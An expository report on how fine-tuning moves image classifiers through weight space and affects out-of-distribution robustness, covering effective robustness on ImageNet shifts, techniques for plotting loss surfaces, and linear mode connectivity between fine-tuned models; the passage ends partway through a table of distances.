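# Geometry of pretrained and fine-tuned weights and out-of-distribution robustness

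## Weights, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Fine-tuning trains a neural network further on data from one task, after a much longer first round of training on broad data. It usually raises accuracy on that task but often lowers accuracy on data that differ systematically from the fine-tuning examples, such as drawings of objects that the network was trained to recognize in photographs. Researchers who study the geometry of weights treat the network's weights before and after fine-tuning as two points in a space. They measure how far apart the points are and how well the networks between and around them perform. Most of the foundational evidence comes from image classifiers of 2020 to 2024.

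### Networks as points in weight space

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image x and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The adjustable numbers in this chain are the network's weights, or parameters. Listing the weights in a fixed order gives the parameter vector θ, and the network can then be written as a function f(x, θ). If the network has d weights, θ is a point in d-dimensional space. In practice d ranges from millions to billions, but lengths, directions and straight lines are defined the same way as in three dimensions.

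Training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. Pretraining starts from random values and ends at the pretrained weights θ0. Fine-tuning starts at θ0 and, after many small steps, ends at the fine-tuned weights θ1. The difference θ1 − θ0 is the displacement, a vector with a length and a direction. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured a displacement 0.38 times as long as θ0 after ordinary fine-tuning of a mid-sized image model. A second fine-tuning run from θ0, with a different learning rate or data order, ends at different weights θ2.

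The size and direction of each step depend on a loss. For a single example the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Averaging over the n examples of a dataset D gives

L_D(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i, θ), y_i),

where y_i is the correct label of image x_i. With D fixed, L_D depends on θ alone, so it assigns a height to every point of weight space. This is the loss surface. The error surface assigns to each point the share of images in D that the network gets wrong. The two can move apart, because a network that grows more confident about images it already classifies correctly lowers its loss without changing its error. The error also changes only in jumps, when the top class of some image flips. It therefore offers no slope to follow, which is why training uses the loss.

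Each dataset has its own pair of surfaces over the same weight space. Fine-tuning moves θ downhill on the loss surface of the fine-tuning data, but the usual objective doesn't depend on the height at θ for any other dataset. That height has to be measured, both at θ1 and at points on the straight line to θ1 from θ0 or from another fine-tuned model, where there may be a barrier of high loss.

### ImageNet and five natural shifts

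In-distribution (ID) data are drawn in the same way as the fine-tuning data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ systematically from the fine-tuning data. In much of this literature, the ID data are ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the OOD data are test sets that other groups later built around the same classes.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used five such test sets. ImageNet-V2 has the mildest shift. Its creators repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, but the resulting data still differed somewhat. *MINT* (2025) gives its size as 10,000 photographs across all 1,000 classes. The other four sets differ from ImageNet by design, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives their sizes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.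 ImageNet-R (for "renditions") has 30,000 images in 200 of the classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. ObjectNet has about 50,000 real photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles or against unusual backgrounds, and 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes, all of which a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Because the images were selected for one kind of network's mistakes, a low score on ImageNet-A means something different for a ResNet than for a model with other training.

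All five are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images after creating them. Synthetic shifts, such as added noise or changed contrast, are easier to produce, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that most techniques for making classifiers robust gave little or no protection against natural shifts.

### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

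Most of the experiments start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which output vectors of the same length. During pretraining on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, the encoders learn to produce similar vectors for matching images and captions and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones.

This is enough to classify images without task-specific training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and passes it through h. One then passes the image through g and picks the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the image vector. If the caption vectors are the columns of a matrix W, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW, so W acts as the final layer of an ordinary classifier. In practice, each column is the average of the vectors for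 a few phrasings of the caption.

Fine-tuning can start from this classifier. The vector θ then contains the weights of the image encoder and the entries of W. End-to-end fine-tuning changes all of them, while linear-classifier fine-tuning changes only W. Because θ0 already works as an ImageNet classifier, researchers can compare θ0 and θ1 on the same test sets. They can't do this directly with a pretrained network whose output layer covers a different set of classes. The terms ID and OOD fit zero-shot CLIP slightly awkwardly because it was not trained on ImageNet's training set, and Wortsman and colleagues avoid them for that reason. The terms remain usable if "in-distribution" always refers to the fine-tuning data.

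### Effective robustness

OOD accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because a model may score well on ImageNet-V2 simply by being a better classifier all round. Taori and colleagues therefore asked how a model's OOD accuracy compares with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models. When each model is a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, the models with standard training lie close to a single rising trend. Let β be the function that gives the OOD accuracy on this trend for each ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the trend:

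ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

The trend is straightest on the logit scale, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)) stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted it for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and obtained

logit β(a) = 0.9225 · logit(a) − 0.4896,

with an R² of 0.996, so the line accounts for nearly all the variation among baseline models.

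Suppose a model P classifies 80% of ImageNet's test images correctly and 73% of ImageNet-V2's. The logit of 0.80 is ln 4, about 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.789, and converting this back into an accuracy gives β = 68.8%. Model P therefore has an effective robustness of 73 − 68.8 = 4.2 percentage points. Suppose another model, Q, scores 86% on ImageNet and 77% on ImageNet-V2. At 86%, the trend gives 76.6%, so Q's effective robustness is only 0.4 points. Q is more accurate on both test sets and is therefore the better classifier to use, but its OOD accuracy is about what baseline models with its ID accuracy would reach, whereas P's is clearly higher than its ID accuracy would predict.

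Models like P were rare. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, the main exceptions at high accuracy had been trained on far more data than ImageNet, and many models trained that way still followed the trend. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model to perform well above the trend on all the shifts. In slides for his talk *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Ludwig Schmidt, a co-author of both the 2020 and the 2021 work, lists gains of 6 to 74 points, depending on the shift.

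These gains depend on the choice of ID test set. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) argue that ImageNet accuracy is a poor baseline for models trained on web images. When they controlled for accuracy on several ID test sets, chosen to cover the training distributions of all the models compared, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. Some of CLIP's effective robustness may therefore depend on which data count as "in distribution". The objection applies less to a direct comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, because a drop in accuracy on sketches from θ0 to θ1 is a loss under any baseline.

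### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness (ρ) throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier work had looked mainly at finished models. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, and tested them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked in the middle of the run and then declined. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks. Networks trained from random weights never showed notable effective robustness. By the end of training, effective robustness had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

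ID and OOD accuracy could both keep rising while this happened, as they would if P turned into Q. The robust networks nevertheless differed in kind from the baseline models. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% (237) of the test images that every baseline model got wrong, which made up 4.8% of the test set. Visual inspection revealed no pattern in those 237 images.

Attempts to preserve the peak in effective robustness failed, including one that tried to reduce forgetting. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Good accuracy on the pretraining data is evidently not enough to preserve effective robustness.

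The damage is easier to see with CLIP because accuracy itself falls. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large version, ViT-L/14@336px, on ImageNet and obtained these accuracies (%).

| Test set | Zero-shot (θ0) | Fine-tuned, linear classifier only | Fine-tuned, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
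| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

End-to-end fine-tuning raises accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowers it by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning only the final layer raises ImageNet accuracy almost as much and does far less damage elsewhere, so most of the harm comes from changing the encoder's weights. End-to-end fine-tuning also raises accuracy on ImageNet-V2, by 6.3 points, but effective robustness there falls from about 5.8 points for the zero-shot model to roughly zero, measured against the trend line of Andreassen and colleagues. The fine-tuned model is therefore about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as its ImageNet accuracy predicts. These effective robustness figures are approximate because the baseline and the accuracies come from different papers.

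ID accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8 points, so the usual practice of tuning on ID data favours the less robust model.

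Newer models show the same loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a base-sized SigLIP 2, an image-text model from 2025, on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.8%, but its mean accuracy over four shifts (the five above without ObjectNet) fell from 71.8% to 60.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A dropped by almost 18 points. They closely followed the CLIP recipe of 2021, and the learning rate can change accuracy under shift by several points, so the size of the fall may be due partly to the recipe as well as the model.

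For the older CLIP ViT-B/16, they report a mean that barely changes, from 59.5% to 59.1%. Scores fall by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 5.5 points on ImageNet-A, but a 9.8-point gain on ImageNet-V2 offsets most of these losses.

Pretraining on more data does not necessarily preserve robustness either. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that compares fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions on several ImageNet-based shifts. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, models pretrained on the largest web collections, such as LAION-2B, could be less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated collections.

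The loss can occur only if θ0 was already good on the shifted data. Morelli and colleagues also report results on two datasets where zero-shot CLIP is weak. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs whose shifted test set comes from other locations, fine-tuning raised OOD macro F1 (F1 averaged over classes) from 11.0 to 35.6. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of the shifted test set from 18.7% to 40.2%. Fine-tuning on such data improves both ID and OOD performance, but the ID score rises more, from 8.7 to 47.2 on iWildCam and from 20.4% to 68.6% on FMoW.

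## How slices of a loss or error surface are drawn

A loss or error surface over millions of weights has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers draw a slice of it along a line or across a plane in weight space. They pick a starting point and one or two directions, lay out a grid of evenly spaced points along them, load the weights at each point into the network, and measure the loss or error on a fixed dataset. They plot the results as a curve for a line or a contour map for a plane, where each contour joins points of equal loss or error.

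At each grid point, the network computes its outputs with one forward pass per example and no training. The number of forward passes for a slice is therefore the number of grid points times the number of examples. Halving the spacing doubles that total for a line and quadruples it for a plane. Every grid point has to use the same examples. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) uses a single fixed batch so that differences in loss reflect only the weights. With a new random batch at each point, differences between the batches would also appear as bumps on the map.

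### The line between two models

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, evaluated the training loss at

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

for a range of values of α. In their main experiments θ0 was the random starting point of training and θ1 the trained network, but the formula works for any two networks with the same architecture. They also drew the line between two separately trained solutions, where the loss rose in the middle.

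A coarse grid can miss a narrow bump. To check for this, Goodfellow and colleagues used 200 values of α between 0 and 1, another 200 between 0 and 0.01, and 200 more between 0.99 and 1. They switched off dropout, which disables random units during training, because its noise would have been visible at this resolution. The finer grids revealed no hidden structure in that network. But for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, zooming in near the starting point revealed a shallow barrier that the full-length plot didn't show.

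A model with two weights can show how a barrier appears on a line plot. Goodfellow and colleagues use the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The midpoint between the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), where the product is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. The loss is about 0.18 at one quarter and three quarters of the way along the line. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is about 0.32, even though the loss stays at zero along the curve w₂ = 1/w₁, which joins the same two solutions.

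Whether the loss falls smoothly on the straight line from random weights to a trained network depends on the setting. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found a smooth fall on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, but in larger settings the loss stayed high until close to the trained network. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, initialization and optimizer and found that the shape of the loss curve along this line did not indicate how test accuracy changed. A line plot is better suited to showing how high the loss is at the weights between the two endpoints.

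A line takes the least compute of any slice, but drawing one still requires evaluating the network at many points. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) used 121 points per line or curve. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that takes about 6 million forward passes, as many as 121 epochs of training, but no backward passes.

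### Random directions and filter normalization

A line between two models shows little about the surroundings of either one. To look around a single model θ*, one can draw two random directions δ and η, with every entry taken from a normal distribution, and plot

f(a, b) = L_D(θ* + aδ + bη).

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such plots mislead when networks differ in the scale of their weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs the same. A step of one unit is then small relative to the large weights but may ruin the layer with small ones. As a result, when two networks compute the same function, one can look flat and the other sharp on the same axes.

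Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a nine-layer network, VGG-9, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. On the line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, the large-batch solution looked flatter. The small-batch solution had the better test accuracy both times. Training with small batches takes more steps per epoch, so weight decay shrank the small-batch network's weights more and left them smaller than the large-batch network's, the reverse of the first experiment. How sharp each solution looked depended on the scale of its weights, which hardly matters in this network because its batch-normalization layers rescale their inputs.

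Their remedy is to rescale the random direction filter by filter. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a fully connected layer. If d_ij is the part of the direction that belongs to filter j of layer i, and θ_ij is the filter itself, the rule is

d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Each part of the direction keeps its random orientation but takes on the length of the filter that it perturbs.

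Suppose a filter has the weights (3, 4), with length 5, and the random draw is (1, −1), with length 1.41. The rule stretches the draw to the filter's length, giving about (3.54, −3.54). In an equivalent network with that layer multiplied by 10, the filter is (30, 40) and the same draw becomes (35.4, −35.4). A step of a = 0.1 changes the filter by a tenth of its length in both networks, so both produce the same plot. Without the rule, that step would change the first filter by 2.8% of its length and the second by 0.28%.

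When Li and colleagues redrew the VGG-9 solutions with filter-normalized directions, the differences in sharpness became much subtler, and the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper, consistent with their higher test error. Normalizing the directions by layer instead of by filter worked less well, and in one case the solution that looked flatter had the higher test error.

The rule also makes the axes easy to interpret. At a = 1 the perturbation is as long as the weights it perturbs, so a step of about 0.38 on such a plot has the same relative length as the fine-tuning displacement Chopra and colleagues measured, which was 0.38 times the length of θ0.

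Since the directions are random, one should repeat the plot with newly drawn ones. Ten draws for VGG-9 gave curves of nearly the same shape. Maps of a 56-layer network without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) differed visibly between draws but were all similarly rugged.

A two-dimensional slice takes much more computation than a line. Li and colleagues used 51 × 51 grids by default, which meant evaluating 2,601 networks, or about 130 million forward passes on the full CIFAR-10 training set. For the 56-layer ResNet this took about an hour on four graphics cards of the time. Their most detailed maps had 251 × 251 points, about 24 times as many. Using fewer images reduces the computation but makes the estimate of the surface noisier. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) evaluates the same 1,024 training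 images at all 1,600 points of a 40 × 40 grid, or about 1.6 million forward passes per map.

Random planes are of little use for comparing θ0 with θ1. In n dimensions, the expected absolute cosine between two random directions is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0008 for a million weights. A random plane through θ0 is therefore almost perpendicular to the displacement θ1 − θ0, and the fine-tuned model lies far from the plane.

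### The plane through three models

Three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane, so a pretrained model and two fine-tuned ones fit exactly on one two-dimensional plot. Garipov and colleagues gave the usual method for drawing it, which has four steps, written here in this report's notation.

1. Take the displacement u = θ1 − θ0 and divide it by its length. This gives the first axis, u1.
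2. Take the other displacement, θ2 − θ0, and subtract the part that runs along u1: v = (θ2 − θ0) − ((θ2 − θ0)·u1) u1.
3. Divide v by its length. This gives the second axis, u2, at a right angle to the first.
4. For each grid point (x, y), load the weights θ0 + x u1 + y u2 and evaluate the network.

Suppose a model has only three weights, and the three points to be plotted are θ0 = (0, 0, 0), θ1 = (2, 0, 0) and θ2 = (1, 2, 2). The displacement from θ0 to θ1 is (2, 0, 0), with length 2, so u1 = (1, 0, 0). The displacement from θ0 to θ2 is (1, 2, 2), and its inner product with u1 is 1. Subtracting its component along u1, (1, 0, 0), leaves v = (0, 2, 2), with length √8 ≈ 2.83, so u2 ≈ (0, 0.71, 0.71). On the map, θ0 is at (0, 0), θ1 at (2, 0) and θ2 at (1, 2.83).

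The map preserves distances and angles. In weight space, θ1 and θ2 are √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 apart, and the points (2, 0) and (1, 2.83) on the map are also 3 apart. Both in weight space and on the map, the displacements have lengths 2 and 3 and an inner product of 2, so the angle between them has cosine 2/(2·3) = 1/3 and is about 70.5 degrees.

Every grid point is a mixture of the three models with coefficients that add up to 1. For example, the grid point (1, 1) has the weights (1, 0.71, 0.71), which equal 0.32 θ0 + 0.32 θ1 + 0.35 θ2 up to rounding. All three coefficients are positive inside the triangle, while points outside it have at least one negative coefficient and are extrapolations beyond the models. The average of θ1 and θ2 lies at (1.5, 1.41), halfway along one side.

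*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), describes a simpler version that skips steps 2 and 3 and uses the two displacements themselves as axes. If one plots these axes at right angles, the three models always land at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The heights are still correct, but the picture no longer shows the lengths of the displacements or the angle between them. In the example, displacements of lengths 2 and 3 would look equally long, and the angle of 70.5 degrees would look like a right angle.

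Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, applied the method of Garipov and colleagues to CLIP. θ0 was the zero-shot model, and θ1 was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵. θ2 was fine-tuned with either a different random seed at the same learning rate or a learning rate ten times smaller. The contours were basin-shaped, and none of the three models lay at the lowest point.

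Two models define only one axis, so the second must be chosen another way. *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (2026), a study of networks with spiking units, runs the first axis from the initial to the final weights and adds a perpendicular second axis, oriented towards the side on which the first training step lies. In the three-dimensional plots of Goodfellow and colleagues, the second axis runs from the line between the initial and final weights to the weights at each point in training. Its direction in weight space changes as training proceeds, so these plots, though they look similar, show many separate lines side by side rather than a single plane.

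### Planes from curvature or from many models

One can also choose the directions using the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss in that direction. At a point where the slope is zero, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λt². The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

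Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, drew planes along the Hessian eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues. The full Hessian of their 56-layer ResNet, with 855,770 weights, would have had over 700 billion entries, so they avoided computing it. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which finds extreme eigenvectors using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product takes two rounds of backpropagation. The first run returns the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. Subtracting it from all the eigenvalues and running the algorithm again yields the eigenvalue at the opposite end of the spectrum.

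The two eigenvalues for the ResNet were 5,007.9 and −16.4. By the formula above, a step of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.25 in the first direction and lowers it by less than 0.001 in the second. The downward slope is easy to miss on a map with equal ranges for both axes, so Böttcher and Wheeler added an enlarged inset to show it.

Researchers choose different pairs of Hessian eigenvectors depending on what they want to see. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses the top two, on the grounds that random filter-normalized directions often miss the sharpest changes. It computes the eigenvectors and the loss map from the same subset of the evaluation data, so the plane shows the sharpest directions for that subset only. Each dataset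 has its own Hessian, so the sharpest direction on photographs may not be the sharpest on sketches.

Böttcher and Wheeler use unit-length Hessian eigenvectors without further normalization. This is adequate for studying one network, but the scale problem remains when comparing two, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 also changes the Hessian.

Slices can use more than two eigenvectors, but the grid grows quickly. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) sample along two to five in *Landscaper*, a software package for analyzing loss surfaces. For language-model checkpoints in two dimensions, they used 11 points per direction, or 121 in total. Five directions at the same resolution would need 161,051 points. Contour maps can't show more than two directions, so for these the package draws tree diagrams of how separate low-loss regions merge as the loss threshold rises.

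Principal component analysis can show more than three models on one map. It finds the plane that minimizes the mean squared distance to a set of points. Li and colleagues applied it to the weights saved after each epoch of training. They subtracted the final weights from each saved vector, stacked the differences into a matrix and took the two directions that explained the most variation. For VGG-9, these two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation along the training path. The same calculation works for a set of fine-tuned models, and for exactly three models it gives the plane through all three.

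When such a map shows four or more models, most of them lie only near the plane, not on it. For example, suppose we add a fourth model, θ3 = (1, 2, 0), to the example above. Its inner products with u1 and u2 are 1 and 1.41, so its dot goes at (1, 1.41). But the weights at that grid point are (1, 1, 1), which is 1.41 away from θ3. The map's height at the dot is therefore the loss of the network with weights (1, 1, 1), and the loss of θ3 has to be computed separately.

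### Separate maps for loss, error and each dataset

Each dataset has its own loss surface and error surface, so a single plane gives several maps. Similarly, *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) defines a loss curve and an error curve as separate functions on the same line.

A map of the loss can slope upward where a map of the error is flat. Garipov and colleagues describe such a case. In a ReLU network with n layers and no bias terms or batch normalization, multiplying all weights by t > 0 multiplies every class score by tⁿ. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the error stays the same, but the loss can change. Suppose a three-layer network of this kind gives the correct one of two classes a score of 4 and the other 0. Halving all weights divides the scores by 8, which raises the cross-entropy loss from ln(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02 to ln(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.47.

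The shape of a map also depends on how the loss is defined. The training-loss maps of Garipov and colleagues include a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. This penalty forms a bowl around the origin regardless of the data, so part of each map's shape is unrelated to classification.

Moving in the same direction through weight space can lower error on one dataset and raise it on another. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the large CLIP model end to end in 2021, for example, its error fell on ImageNet but rose on ImageNet-A. A map of the average error would hide this conflict, and showing it is the main reason for drawing the plane. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues therefore evaluated ImageNet training loss, ImageNet test error and error under the five shifts on the same plane.

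Training and test loss can differ even without a deliberate shift in the data. For DenseNet-121, a network with about 7 million weights, Böttcher and Wheeler found a point on the Hessian plane where the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the trained model but the test loss was high.

Drawing loss and error together takes almost no extra computation, because both come from the same class scores, but each additional dataset needs its own forward passes. A modest 21 × 21 grid has 441 points, so evaluating it on the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test set takes about 22 million forward passes. Adding ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A brings the total to about 65 million. The full ImageNet training set would need over 500 million, so it is more practical to compute the training loss on a fixed subset.

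Maps compared side by side also need the same vertical scale, since automatic scaling can make a shallow bowl look as deep as a steep one. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* uses a vertical axis from 0 to 4.5 for all six maps.

### Recomputing batch-normalization statistics

Networks with batch normalization need one more step at each grid point. A batch-normalization layer subtracts the mean μ from each of its inputs and divides by the standard deviation σ. During training it computes μ and σ from the current batch, and at test time it uses stored values accumulated during training. A network at a grid point between two trained models has never trained, so it has no stored values of its own, and they must be computed.

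Averaging the two trained models' stored statistics doesn't generally give the right statistics for the model with averaged weights. Suppose a unit outputs w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where the inputs a₁ and a₂ are independent and have a variance of 1. The output's variance is w₁² + w₂². If one model has the weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both have stored a variance of 1. Their average has the weights (0.5, 0.5) and a true variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71. Dividing by the averaged value of 1 leaves the output's scale almost 30% too small, so the following layers receive inputs on a scale that neither trained model used. The resulting rise in loss would look like a barrier between the models, even though the incorrect statistics caused it.

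Garipov and colleagues therefore recompute μ and σ at each point with one additional pass over the data. This doubles the computation for the map if the pass covers the same images as the evaluation. When Li and colleagues draw a line between two models, they instead interpolate the stored values along with the weights. This reproduces the exact loss at both ends, but the interpolated values still don't match the network's activations in the middle, so the two methods can give different barrier heights for the same two networks. For their random planes, Li and colleagues leave the batch-normalization parameters unperturbed. The vision transformers in CLIP use layer normalization, which computes its statistics afresh for each example, so their maps don't need a separate pass to recompute μ and σ.

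## When fine-tuned models share a basin, and when they do not

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights θ0 share a basin if the loss stays low everywhere on the straight line between them. The average of the two models is the midpoint of this line, so it performs badly if the loss is much higher there than at the ends. Image classifiers fine-tuned from the same θ0 usually share a basin, though a high learning rate can put them in different ones. Some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same θ0 don't share a basin.

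### The barrier formula

For two models θ1 and θ2 and a dataset D, the barrier is

B(θ1, θ2) = max over α of [ L_D((1 − α)θ1 + αθ2) − (1 − α)L_D(θ1) − αL_D(θ2) ],

with α between 0 and 1. The first term is the loss of the interpolated model. The other two subtract the height, at the same α, of a straight line drawn between the losses of θ1 and θ2.

Suppose θ1 has a loss of 0.20 and θ2 a loss of 0.40, and the interpolated models at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have losses of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50. The straight line between the two endpoint losses is at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 at these points, so the loss exceeds it by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15. The barrier on this grid is the largest of these differences, 0.30. Two trained models are linearly mode-connected if there is no notable barrier between them, where "mode" means a trained model with low loss.

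Some researchers use the error instead of the loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean error of the two endpoints. Subtracting the mean makes little difference if the endpoints are about equally good. But if the error falls steadily from 40% at one end to 20% at the other, their formula gives a barrier of 10 points, while the formula above, applied to error, gives zero. The choice of formula therefore matters more for the line from θ0 to θ1 than for the line between two fine-tuned models.

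### Networks trained from scratch

Separately trained networks usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them, although a curved path of low loss often joins them. Frankle and colleagues used a four-step test, called instability analysis, to find how much training two networks have to share before the barrier disappears.

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
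3. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random changes to the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two results.

They averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders and counted two networks as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

With k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. Only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had copies that ended up connected. For all the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line between copies rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing a short first stage of training was enough to remove the barrier in test error.

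| Network | Dataset | Copies connected from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and trained every copy for a full-length run. On CIFAR-10 the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the result depended on the network's state at step k rather than on the remaining training time.

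The result also depends on whether error is measured on training or test images. On ImageNet, barriers were slightly higher in training error than in test error, so ResNet-50 became connected later by training error, and Inception-v3 never did within the range tested. *Model Merging* (2026) still introduces connectivity with instability analysis, using the barrier in loss rather than error.

### Image classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights

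Two fine-tuning runs from θ0 share all of pretraining, so the results of Frankle and colleagues suggest that they should end up connected. But fine-tuning also changes the training data and often replaces the output layer, so this prediction needs to be tested separately. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from random weights on the same data.

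The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and four target datasets, with 50,000 training images from each. For CheXpert, the network has to check chest X-rays for five conditions. The other three datasets come from DomainNet and show the same 345 classes in different styles: photographs ("real"), clip art, and quick drawings by players of an online game ("quickdraw"). The output layer started from random weights. The ResNet-50 had no batch-normalization layers, so there were no batch statistics to recompute for the interpolated networks.

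Two fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some points on the line between their weights performed slightly better than either network. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers. Starting both from the same random weights made the barriers slightly smaller but did not remove them, as in the k = 0 experiments of Frankle and colleagues.

The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. The table gives the distances between pairs of networks that Neyshabur and colleagues measured.

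| Target data | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned network and θ0 | Two networks from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet real | 193 | 165 | 815 |
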